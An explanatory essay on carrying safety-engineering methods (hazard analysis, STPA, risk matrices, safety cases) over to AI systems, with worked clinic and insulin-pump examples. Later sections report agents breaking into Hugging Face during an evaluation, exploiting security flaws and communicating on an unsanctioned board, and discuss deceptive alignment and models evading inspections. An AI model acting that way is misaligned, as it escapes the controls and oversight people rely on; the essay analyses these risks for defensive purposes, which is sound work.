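# AI safety as safety engineering: hazard analysis, assurance cases and standards

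## Where the approach comes from and what it means by safety

Safety engineering is the practice of working out how a system could harm people, property or the environment, and then making that harm unlikely enough to accept. Aviation, nuclear power and rail depend on it. Some engineers and researchers think AI developers should do the same by searching systematically for a system's hazards, arguing from evidence that it is safe enough for its use, and meeting agreed standards. Others doubt that methods used for brakes and reactors can work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that use them. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what "safety" covers.

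### The basic terms

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a system requirement as a statement of the functions that will satisfy somebody's intent or needs. For an electric garage door, one requirement is that the door closes when the owner presses a button. If a child crawls under the door while it is closing, the child is in danger even though nothing has broken and the door is meeting that requirement.

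A hazard is a condition or state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a garage door coming down with somebody underneath. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and engineers often multiply the two. A door that dents a car roof every winter and a door that very rarely kills somebody can have the same product, so it helps to look at both numbers. A safety requirement is a demand that engineers add to make a hazard rarer or its consequences milder. For example, the door might have to stop and go back up whenever something interrupts a light beam across the opening. Engineers add this requirement because a child could be under the door, even though the owner never asked for it.

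Faults and failures are things that go wrong inside the system. Usage varies between industries, and Khlaaf follows an international vocabulary standard for software. A programmer makes an error, the error leaves a fault in the program, and a failure happens when the system can no longer perform a required function. A mistyped instruction can sit in the door's controller for years before the door fails to reverse.

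The child under the moving door was a hazard even though nothing had failed, and cases like this are why safety engineers organise their work around hazards. Some AI researchers have defined safety as the prevention of failures due to accidents. Many parts fail without hurting anybody, and Khlaaf objects that the relationship between individual failures and accidents can be hard to determine.

Safety also differs from security, mainly in that safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from its surroundings, which often include people who want to harm it. A burglar who copies the remote control's signal is a security threat. If the burglar can also bring the door down on somebody, the threat is a safety matter too, so Khlaaf allows a threat to count as one type of hazard.

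### Worn parts and wrong designs

The lamp behind the light beam will eventually burn out. Nobody can predict when, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands of lamps knows how long they last on average. Engineers call this a random failure. They can calculate the mean time between such failures, or the chance that a lamp and its spare both die in the same week. Hardware methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system part by part and work out what happens if each one breaks, suit random failures.

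Suppose instead that the programmer told the controller to check the beam only at the moment when the door starts to move. Every door the factory makes will then have the same flaw. Replacing the lamp does not help, and neither does adding a spare controller, because the spare runs the same program and will fail in the same situation. This is a systematic failure. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard that Khlaaf quotes, describes such failures as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design", or of documentation and similar factors.

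Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, but they can look random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same stored value at the same time. Whether the program fails depends on split-second timing, although the cause is in the design. An engineer could estimate how often the timing causes a failure, but the estimate would not reveal what is wrong with the program. In Khlaaf's view, measuring software as if it failed at random draws attention away from the design problems that matter.

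Software engineers in safety-critical industries have a different remedy. They assess how much a failure would matter, and the more it matters, the more rigorously they write and check the program. This remedy is also less effective for machine learning, because developers design the procedure by which a model learns, and that design, Khlaaf writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A team can write flawless training software and still produce a model that behaves badly. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is also hard to apply to such models.

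Khlaaf advocates the engineering approach, but she concedes that the hardware methods do not suit AI models and that the software methods suit them only in part. She wants to carry over the wider practice around those methods, in which engineers study the whole system in its setting and ask what harm it could do there.

### The workshops

The first Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), held in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018, gave people who wanted to bring this practice to AI a regular meeting place. SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that dates from 1979, hosted it. Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST chaired the workshop with Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Of the seventeen workshop papers listed in SAFECOMP's *Conference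 Program and Practical Information* (2018), six have automated vehicles in their titles. Others deal with unmanned aircraft, autonomous weapons and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and one takes what its title calls a psychopathological approach to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

The steering committee included Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of that last paper; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who is among the best-known proponents of value alignment; and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, who also gave the keynote. The call for papers, which Faria (2018), in *WAISE 2018*, forwarded to a mailing list of safety engineers, listed value alignment and reward hacking (when a system collects its reward without doing the job) alongside standards and certification. So the alignment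 researchers and the safety engineers were not separate communities at the start. They may already have found each other puzzling, though, since Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and colleagues presented a paper on the differences between "AI and system safety mindsets" and their effect on the safety of autonomous vehicles.

Two sister workshops took the idea to the large AI conferences. The first SafeAI was due to meet in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Espinoza organised it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Its topics ranged from certification to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Much the same group ran AISafety at the International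 Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that the edition of 4 August 2024, in Jeju, South Korea, received eleven submissions and accepted eight, on subjects such as autonomous driving, object detection and the recognition of AI-generated text.

WAISE is the one that has clearly lasted. It held its eighth edition in Stockholm in September 2025, and SafeComp listed the ninth for Valencia on 22 September 2026. The other two are harder to trace. SafeAI met at AAAI at least until February 2023, when Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) edited its *Proceedings*. Russell was still contributing then: dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, includes a paper of which he is a co-author, on learning a reward from several human teachers.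 But SafeAI is not among the 49 workshops that Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, name for that year. AISafety is likewise missing from IJCAI's published workshop list for 2025 and from IJCAI's list for 2026, which does have newer workshops on the safety of AI agents and of "physical AI". (The SafeAI (2026) workshop at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, is a different series with the same name.)

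Most of this experience comes from systems with a fairly definite job, which matters for the wider argument because a frontier model does not have one. WAISE had nine papers in 2025. Judging by the titles in Törngren, Gallina and colleagues (2025), *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, only one is about making large language models safer, by hardening them against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Two more use generative AI as a tool for analysing other systems. The others include papers on robots that work beside people, a predictor of diabetes complications, and single-pixel image defects.

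### The case for system safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made a general case for the approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He draws on Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that covers unsafe control and interaction as well as broken parts. His central claim is that developers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system rather than to any one component. Whether a garage door motor is safe, for example, depends on the door it moves and whether children play nearby. For AI, Dobbe wants the analysis to include the context of use, the people affected, and the surrounding institutions.

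If Dobbe is right, testing a model on its own can establish little about safety. This would not show that hazard analysis will succeed where such tests fall short. He relies on decades of experience with automation in safety-critical fields, and applying that experience to a general-purpose model requires a separate argument.

Heidy Khlaaf comes from the same tradition. She worked on safety-critical software at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. Between those two jobs, the security company Trail of Bits published her 2023 position paper. The paper's claim about terminology bears most directly on the rest of the AI safety field.

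### Whether alignment amounts to safety

Khlaaf quotes a definition of value alignment as designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviours align with human values throughout their operation. Many people in AI call this work "safety". Khlaaf thinks they have confused two established engineering concepts.

Her argument starts from the engineering definition of safety, which concerns harm to a system's surroundings, including harm from a system that meets its specification, as in the example of the garage door with the child underneath. A system requirement, by contrast, expresses what somebody wants the system to do. Alignment, the demand that an AI system conform to human values and intentions, is one type of system requirement, because values and intentions are also things that people want, and subjective ones. Evidence that a system is aligned therefore shows only that it does what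 somebody wanted. It doesn't show whether the system will hurt anyone in doing so, or whether something will go wrong in the attempt, so a developer who has demonstrated alignment has not yet demonstrated safety.

Khlaaf writes that this confusion has allowed developers to "abdicate safety by equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". One of her examples is the use of people to label data and correct a model's outputs, which some take as a sign that the system is inherently aligned and needs no further safety measures. The distinction between being safe and meeting intent holds however common this is.

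An alignment researcher could easily answer the garage door example by saying that nobody's values, properly stated, include crushing children, so a door that really followed its owner's values would stop. On this view, the intent could include avoiding harm from the beginning.

Khlaaf argues that even if developers specify alignment so as to prevent harm, they still need risk assessments and additional oversight, however good their intent, because complex systems with unknown failure modes produce harms that nobody explored in advance. This seems right as a point about evidence. "Do not hurt anyone" is a fine instruction for an automatic door, but someone still has to examine the door to discover that its light beam runs at knee height and a crawling child passes beneath it.

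However, "Reverse when the beam breaks" is a safety requirement that also describes what the system is intended to do. If intended behaviour can include an instruction to avoid harm, then alignment and safety overlap, and Khlaaf's further claim that alignment should not count as a subset of safety looks too strong. A safety requirement differs from an ordinary one because it comes from an analysis of what could go wrong, and some alignment work could meet that test.

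A second, deeper objection is that Khlaaf treats alignment as a matter of what developers specify, while many alignment researchers worry that training will produce a system whose goals nobody specified. A capable system that pursues the wrong goals is a condition that can lead to harm, so it is a hazard by Khlaaf's own definition, and work to prevent it is safety work in the engineer's sense.

A safety engineer can accept all of this and still conclude that alignment is not enough for safety, but can no longer claim that alignment is not part of safety. Misalignment becomes one hazard among others, such as faulty training data, operators who trust the system too much, and aligned systems used in the wrong setting. Alignment techniques are one way to reduce that hazard, and their developers must provide evidence that they work, just as the maker of the light beam must. This looks like the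 best version of Khlaaf's position, though it is milder than the one she published.

The two sides can still dispute whether misalignment is a hazard like the others on the list. Engineers generally protect against a hazard with several barriers and hope that the barriers fail independently. Khlaaf's scheme includes security threats as hazards, but the attacker in such threats is usually outside the system. Unlike a garage door with a light beam, a capable system with the wrong goals might look for ways around its own safeguards. It might also behave well during inspections, in which case engineers could no longer treat those safeguards and the inspections as independent protections.

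## How hazard analysis is applied to AI systems

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, which engineers must identify before they can guard against them. The main methods differ in where they start. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts that could break, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with who or what controls the system.

### Going part by part

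According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, on military technology and later in the Apollo programme. The analyst fills in a table where each row lists one way a part can fail and the effects of that failure.

Suppose a clinic has bought a classifier that scores how likely a photographed mole or other skin lesion is to be cancer. A clinician uses the score in deciding whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. Some rows of the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are easy to fill in. A scratched camera lens blurs the photograph and makes the score unreliable. A network fault leaves the clinician to decide without a score. The row for the classifier itself is harder. The analyst can correctly write that it may call a melanoma harmless, but that doesn't specify which melanomas it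 would miss or why, and a failure rate measured in one group of patients may be wrong for another.

Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuited to machine learning partly because a model's failures are systematic rather than random. FMEA also covers only defects in single parts, so it misses harm that comes from parts working together. She would keep it for component defects, within a wider analysis. She is partly criticizing Raji and colleagues, who proposed FMEA for internal audits of AI in 2020. FMEA still seems usable as a checklist if the failure rates are left out, but a checklist of parts will not reveal problems in how they interact.

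### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson built STPA on the idea that accidents happen when control fails to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects. The clinic can illustrate all four steps of STPA.

The analysts identify losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that a stakeholder cannot accept. Here, the losses include a patient dying of a cancer that doctors could have treated earlier and a patient having a needless biopsy. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. The main hazard here is that a patient with a cancerous lesion is not on the way to a specialist. This state can last for months before it does irreversible damage, which gives people time to notice and correct it. The analysts also draw a boundary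 around whatever they can influence. Sunlight causes many skin cancers, but it lies outside the boundary because neither the clinic nor the software supplier can control it.

The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, showing each controller, the process it controls, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. The clinician controls the patient's care and can refer the patient, send the patient home, or ask for another photograph in a few months. The clinician's feedback is the lesion's appearance, the patient's history and the classifier's score. Above the clinician, managers decide when staff must use the classifier, and the supplier sets the minimum score that triggers a warning.

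Drawing this diagram reveals that the hospital sends back biopsy results for the patients it sees, but nobody reports back on the patients who went home. A clinician or classifier that misses melanomas may therefore appear to have an excellent record.

An **unsafe control action** is one that, in a particular context, leads to a hazard if it is taken or if it is omitted. For example, sending a patient home is usually right, but it is unsafe when the patient's lesion is cancerous. The analysts check every control action for four ways it could be unsafe.

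| How the action is unsafe | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|
| Missing | The clinician does not refer a patient whose lesion is cancerous. |
| Given | The clinician refers a patient with a harmless lesion, who then has a needless biopsy. |
| Mistimed | The clinician refers a patient with melanoma only after months of repeat photographs. |
| Too long or too short | The clinician stops the repeat photographs before a slow-growing cancer has visibly changed. |

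A referral happens at one moment, so the last row uses monitoring, which goes on for a while.

For each unsafe control action, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe what could cause it. For example, a patient with melanoma might get no referral because the feedback to the clinician is wrong. This could happen if the supplier trained the classifier on few photographs of dark skin, and it gives this patient's melanoma a low score. Or the feedback might be right, but the clinician no longer takes a high score seriously after a week of false alarms.

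The analysts also consider what could go wrong after a correct decision. The clinician may press "refer", but the hospital's system rejects the form because it has no photograph, and nobody sees the rejection. Even if the form arrives, a clerk may put the patient at the back of the queue because the form shows a low score.

The causes then become safety requirements. The supplier must report missed cancers separately for different skin tones. The clinician must write down an opinion before seeing the score. The clinic must check some months later whether any patient it sent home has since been diagnosed with cancer. An FMEA might well have found the rejected form, but it would be less likely to identify the clerk's role, because the clerk read the score correctly and followed the rules.

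### Rating the risks

STPA produces a long list of problems without ranking them. To rank hazards, Khlaaf uses a table from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, with severity categories adapted to AI. The table combines four levels of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with five levels of frequency: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable).

One of her sample entries is a skin cancer classifier whose training data poorly represents some groups. When somebody uses it on non-white skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign. She rates this 2B, critical and probable. (She enters the poor data as the hazard. In the STPA of the clinic it is a cause, and the hazard is the patient without a referral.)

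Both the number and the letter in the rating are open to argument. Khlaaf's first category includes death, and melanoma kills people, so an assessor could reasonably write 1B. Her second category also fits, because it includes discrimination that may result in physical harm. Khlaaf says that determining the probability of failures in AI systems is an open problem, and she leaves the method to later work. The B is therefore a judgement and not a measured failure rate, though it can still help a team decide what to fix first.

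Khlaaf wants assessors to recalculate the ratings after each set of mitigations until no undesirable risk remains. Her sample entry stops before that stage, but it is easy to continue. If the supplier adds thousands of photographs of darker skin and new tests show far fewer missed cancers, the assessors might move the entry from 2B to 2D. The severity rating stays at 2 because a missed cancer is as bad as before. If the clinic instead tells staff to ignore the score for patients with darker skin, this removes the false reassurance, but those patients now get less help than everyone else, which is a new hazard for the assessors to rate.

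### Attempts on AI systems

Khlaaf had already tried hazard analysis at OpenAI on Codex, a language model that wrote computer programs (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*). The hazards of such models were poorly understood, so the team began by testing what Codex could do. It could handle relationships between two or three variables but performed poorly with four or more. It failed whenever a task required several processes to share data in the right order. A single word in a request often determined whether the program was correct. The team then assessed hazards by probability and severity, and also considered whether the harm would fall mainly on one group.

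Starting from capabilities makes sense when nobody knows what a system might do, but the analysis soon goes out of date. Later models far exceed Codex's limits, so any rating that relied on those limits no longer holds. Khlaaf herself later criticised the framework for other reasons. She argued that its list of places to look for hazards, such as "application" and "system design", was too general to guide a search, and that it was unclear how to repeat the analysis across many applications.

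Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Like Khlaaf, they left out methods designed for hardware reliability. They "strongly recommended" risk tables like the one above but only "encouraged" the use of STPA. They also warned that the established techniques would not be enough without tests for dangerous capabilities.

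In 2024, Rismani and her co-authors tested STPA more directly by applying it to three AI systems in medicine and creative work. The systems used linear regression, reinforcement learning and a text-to-image model. The regression system was being developed in the Netherlands to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The team found that STPA's main concepts and steps worked for these systems with a few adaptations, and published a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

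In one adaptation of STPA, Rismani and colleagues counted all types of harm as valid losses, including psychological ones, because people disagree more about what counts as harm from AI than about whether a plane crash is a loss. They also found that STPA helped to connect each harm with somebody who could prevent it. Their evidence is mostly their own experience of doing the three analyses, plus comments from four people who tried an early draft of the guideline. It shows that STPA can be used on quite different models, but not that it makes them safer.

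Developers have been slow to adopt hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) attributes this to the labour it takes and the need for experienced safety engineers, and proposes that language models do part of the analysis while people oversee the critical steps. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an AI agent used inside a company and found causes of harm that a less structured search may miss.

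### What Google's experience can show

Google has better evidence on effort and results, though for ordinary software. Mylius cites a 2021 account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in Google's systems. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. John Thomas co-wrote both that account and the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral judge of the method.

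Falzone, the other author, described later work in an article with Ben Treynor Sloss, published in December 2024 by USENIX, a computing association. The article reports that analyzing a very complex system takes some engineer-weeks, and that Google has found hundreds of loss scenarios this way. Its main example is a 2021 outage involving a Google program that automatically cuts the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, so it scheduled a drastic cut. The designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that people could intervene, but nobody had arranged for the program to notify anyone. The system remained in a hazardous state for weeks before the cut took effect.

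*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a second case, in which nothing failed. A system that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps compared each new list of closures with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. If a closure got lost on the way, the next comparison would show no difference, so the system would never resend it and drivers would see an open road indefinitely. The engineers found the flaw in the design before it caused an incident.

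These results are good evidence that STPA finds serious design flaws in large software systems at a reasonable cost. Much of what surrounds an AI model, such as filters, permissions and monitoring, is software of this kind, so the results should apply to it fairly well.

Google's results carry over less well to the model itself. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that the scenarios lead engineers to the exact lines of code responsible for a possible outage, but a neural network has no such lines. A misaligned model might also try to evade checks, which the quota program did not do when it made its cut. And Google has published no measured comparison with another method, so its successes do not show how much a different kind of careful review would have found.

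Holthaus acknowledges that learners need guidance from somebody with experience, and that most of the people who attended Google's three-day workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. This happened even though Google has in-house experts and examples from its own products, so a written guideline such as PHASE will probably not be enough for beginners elsewhere.

### Systems without a definite use

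Unlike the clinic's classifier, a frontier model has many uses. Khlaaf proposes defining its operational design domain, the stated conditions and uses for which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. She extends it to AI in general, with categories that include the application, the users and the groups of people who might suffer discrimination.

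She argues that without such a statement, nobody can assess a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses and therefore too many risks. She says developers should assess each intended use separately. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle.

The clinic example shows why this is sensible. Its domain might be adult patients, one type of camera, skin tones that the training data covers well, and a clinician who makes the decision. Khlaaf's entry lists an end user but no clinician. If that user photographs a mole at home, nobody with medical training can overrule a low score, so the same classifier needs a new assessment.

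The comparison with aviation also gives some support for testing models on their own. Regulators certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them. An engine's certificate does not make an aircraft safe, but it saves each aircraft manufacturer from assessing the engine from scratch. Tests of a model could be reused in a similar way, provided that developers can state the limits within which the results hold. Engine makers can state such limits for temperature and thrust, but this is much harder for a language model.

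Agents, which carry out tasks through actions they choose themselves, are a more serious difficulty. A company that gives an agent email, a web browser and the ability to run programs could state its domain as "office work", which rules out almost nothing. The agent can also leave its domain on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares them to a colleague who exploits unknown security flaws to get work done. People can generally predict their colleagues, but the post forecasts that agents will become harder to predict as they become more capable. That makes STPA harder to apply, because its last step depends on imagining how a controller might reach a bad decision.

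The agents were also taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so an operational design domain limited to the uses OpenAI sold to customers would not have covered the danger.

A defender of Khlaaf's approach can reply that evaluating a model, or using it only inside a company, is also a deployment. Each has a purpose, staff who grant access and can stop the run, and logs that provide feedback. Analysts can examine either kind of deployment before it starts. They can begin with a loss, such as damage to somebody else's computers, and work backwards to the access that would make it possible, without having to predict every goal an agent might pursue.

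The Hugging Face case gives this reply some support. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A control diagram of the intended arrangement would have shown no links between agents. An analyst could have asked how staff would find out if such a link existed, just as someone at Google could have asked who would hear about the quota cut. These questions are easier to think of in hindsight, and a capable agent may find a route that no analyst considered.

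Khlaaf's argument therefore holds if "use" includes tests and internal work, and if the domain of an open-ended agent describes its access as well as its tasks. Analysts can list an agent's accounts, network connections and spending limits even when they cannot list its jobs. The argument is weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anybody can then deploy the model without a hazard analysis. Even when a model stays on the developer's own computers, a limit on access protects people only if the agent cannot get round it. Somebody has to show this with evidence, in a safety case.

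## Assurance cases and the dispute over their use for frontier AI

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property. A safety case is an assurance case that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and ways to prevent it, while a safety case has to show why those measures are enough.

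### The parts of a safety case

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Nobody can judge that claim without knowing what its terms mean, so Hawkins adds context. A design document identifies the pump, a user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a test from British safety regulation.

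The pump's hazard log lists three hazards: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the pump causes an infection. Hawkins therefore divides the top claim into three sub-claims, one for each hazard. The argument is that the pump is adequately safe if the list is complete and the makers have dealt with every hazard on it. Engineers keep dividing the sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. Hawkins's example stops before that point, but the evidence on low blood sugar might include tests in which the pump stopped at a maximum dose.

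Engineers most often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part its own shape.

| Part of the argument | Shape in GSN | Example from the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or sub-claim ("goal") | Rectangle | The pump is adequately safe for routine use. |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The user's guide defines routine use. |
| Reasoning ("strategy") | Parallelogram | Deal with each hazard in the log in turn. |
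| Evidence ("solution") | Circle | Test records for the maximum dose |

Arrows connect the shapes, so a reader can follow any claim down to its evidence. A rectangle with nothing underneath is a claim that nobody has supported yet, and such gaps are much easier to spot in a diagram than in a long written document.

A defeater is a stated reason the argument might fail. Suppose earlier pumps caused allergic reactions in some patients, and the hazard log doesn't mention allergies. The pump could still hurt somebody even if all three sub-claims were true. This omission is an undercutting defeater, because it means the top claim doesn't follow from the sub-claims. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists two other types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the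 evidence, for example because the laboratory tested an older version of the pump.

In Hawkins's example, the makers add allergies to the log and a fourth sub-claim to the argument. But they may have missed other hazards too, so they also have to argue that their search was thorough and give users a way to report new ones. Another possible defeater is that users might modify the pump. The makers can dismiss it because their tests show the pump is tamper-proof, but Hawkins would still record it so that reviewers know somebody checked. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, treat a case as incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

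### From design to retirement

Some of the evidence for the pump's safety only becomes available after it goes on sale. For example, engineers need training records and audits from actual use to tell whether people follow the user's guide. Engineers therefore start a safety case during design, when they can still change the product cheaply in response to a defeater, and update the case until the system is retired.

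The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators were moving away from detailed rules, which can lag behind a fast-changing industry. Instead, regulators set goals and companies had to show how they met them. This approach appealed to people who were thinking about AI.

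### The Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Most likely, fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and a hot duct ignited it. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

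Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups, and the ministry's team then rated it "tolerable". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, examined the wider practice in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main criticisms, as Hawkins summarises them, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She also objected that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much.

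Supporters of safety cases reply that defeaters and independent review counter this bias. Hawkins wants developers to look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument, and then have outsiders look for more. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* adds that experienced practitioners already understood most of the issues Leveson raised, and that mature regulatory systems such as Britain's had largely dealt with them.

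The Nimrod shows how this reply can fail in practice. Its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Wilkinson could fairly answer that this was not a mature system, since safety cases for military aircraft became compulsory only in 2002. Defeaters can also be a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks authors to record their reasons when they dismiss one.

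There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. "The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" also acknowledges that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, without conclusive evidence that it works.

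### How AI developers took up the idea

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify deploying advanced systems, and noted that six British industries already used them. The paper was concerned with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched what such a case might contain. Its top claim is that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, which they define as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They support this claim with an "inability argument" that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and evaluators test whether the model has them. Once a model does have them,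 the developer must instead argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

The UK's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers later wrote templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks.

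Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed these commitments in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) and found that no company had clearly promised a rigorous case that its most powerful systems posed very little risk, or explained how anyone would enforce such a promise. OpenAI's framework, for example, required the company to reduce risks to a certain level before deployment but did not specifically require such a case.

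Anthropic has since committed to publishing "risk reports". Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the first one in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Outside reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the company had shown that the risk was very low. Anthropic then promised similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version of the company's framework, the reports are due every three to six months.

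### The York critique

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice behind it. All three authors work at the University of York, long a centre of research on safety cases.

Their main objection is that the AI versions justify a release after the developer has built the model. The developer tests the finished model, finds nothing too dangerous, and argues for releasing it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. For a frontier model, those decisions might include which data to remove before training, or whether to use an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They find little about such decisions in the AI literature.

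They also object that some of these cases attach evidence to a claim without an argument in between. Their example is a template in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack". But in GSN the lowest claims normally rest directly on evidence, as they do in Hawkins's method and in the York researchers' own diagram. The template's claim is too broad for that. If a model fails fifty hacking tests, that is direct evidence that it couldn't pass those tests with the tools it had. Concluding that there is "no risk" also requires an argument that the tests cover the dangerous cases, that nobody will give the model better tools, and that the model performed as well as it could.

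Feakins and colleagues conclude that the original reason for using safety cases may no longer apply. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both cited the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them for AI. If AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record is no longer a reason to trust the AI versions. Feakins and colleagues think developers should then describe what they are doing in other terms.

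### The York alternative

Feakins and colleagues also offer an example of how to do better, a GSN diagram whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazardous events. In one, the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and in operation.

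They work through the weapons hazard step by step. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant document. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and must also consider side effects, such as human feedback's tendency to make models flatter their users.

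This is more informative than a list of test scores, because a reviewer can ask at each stage whether the developer could have done more. It would also cover evaluations such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which a case that starts at release would miss.

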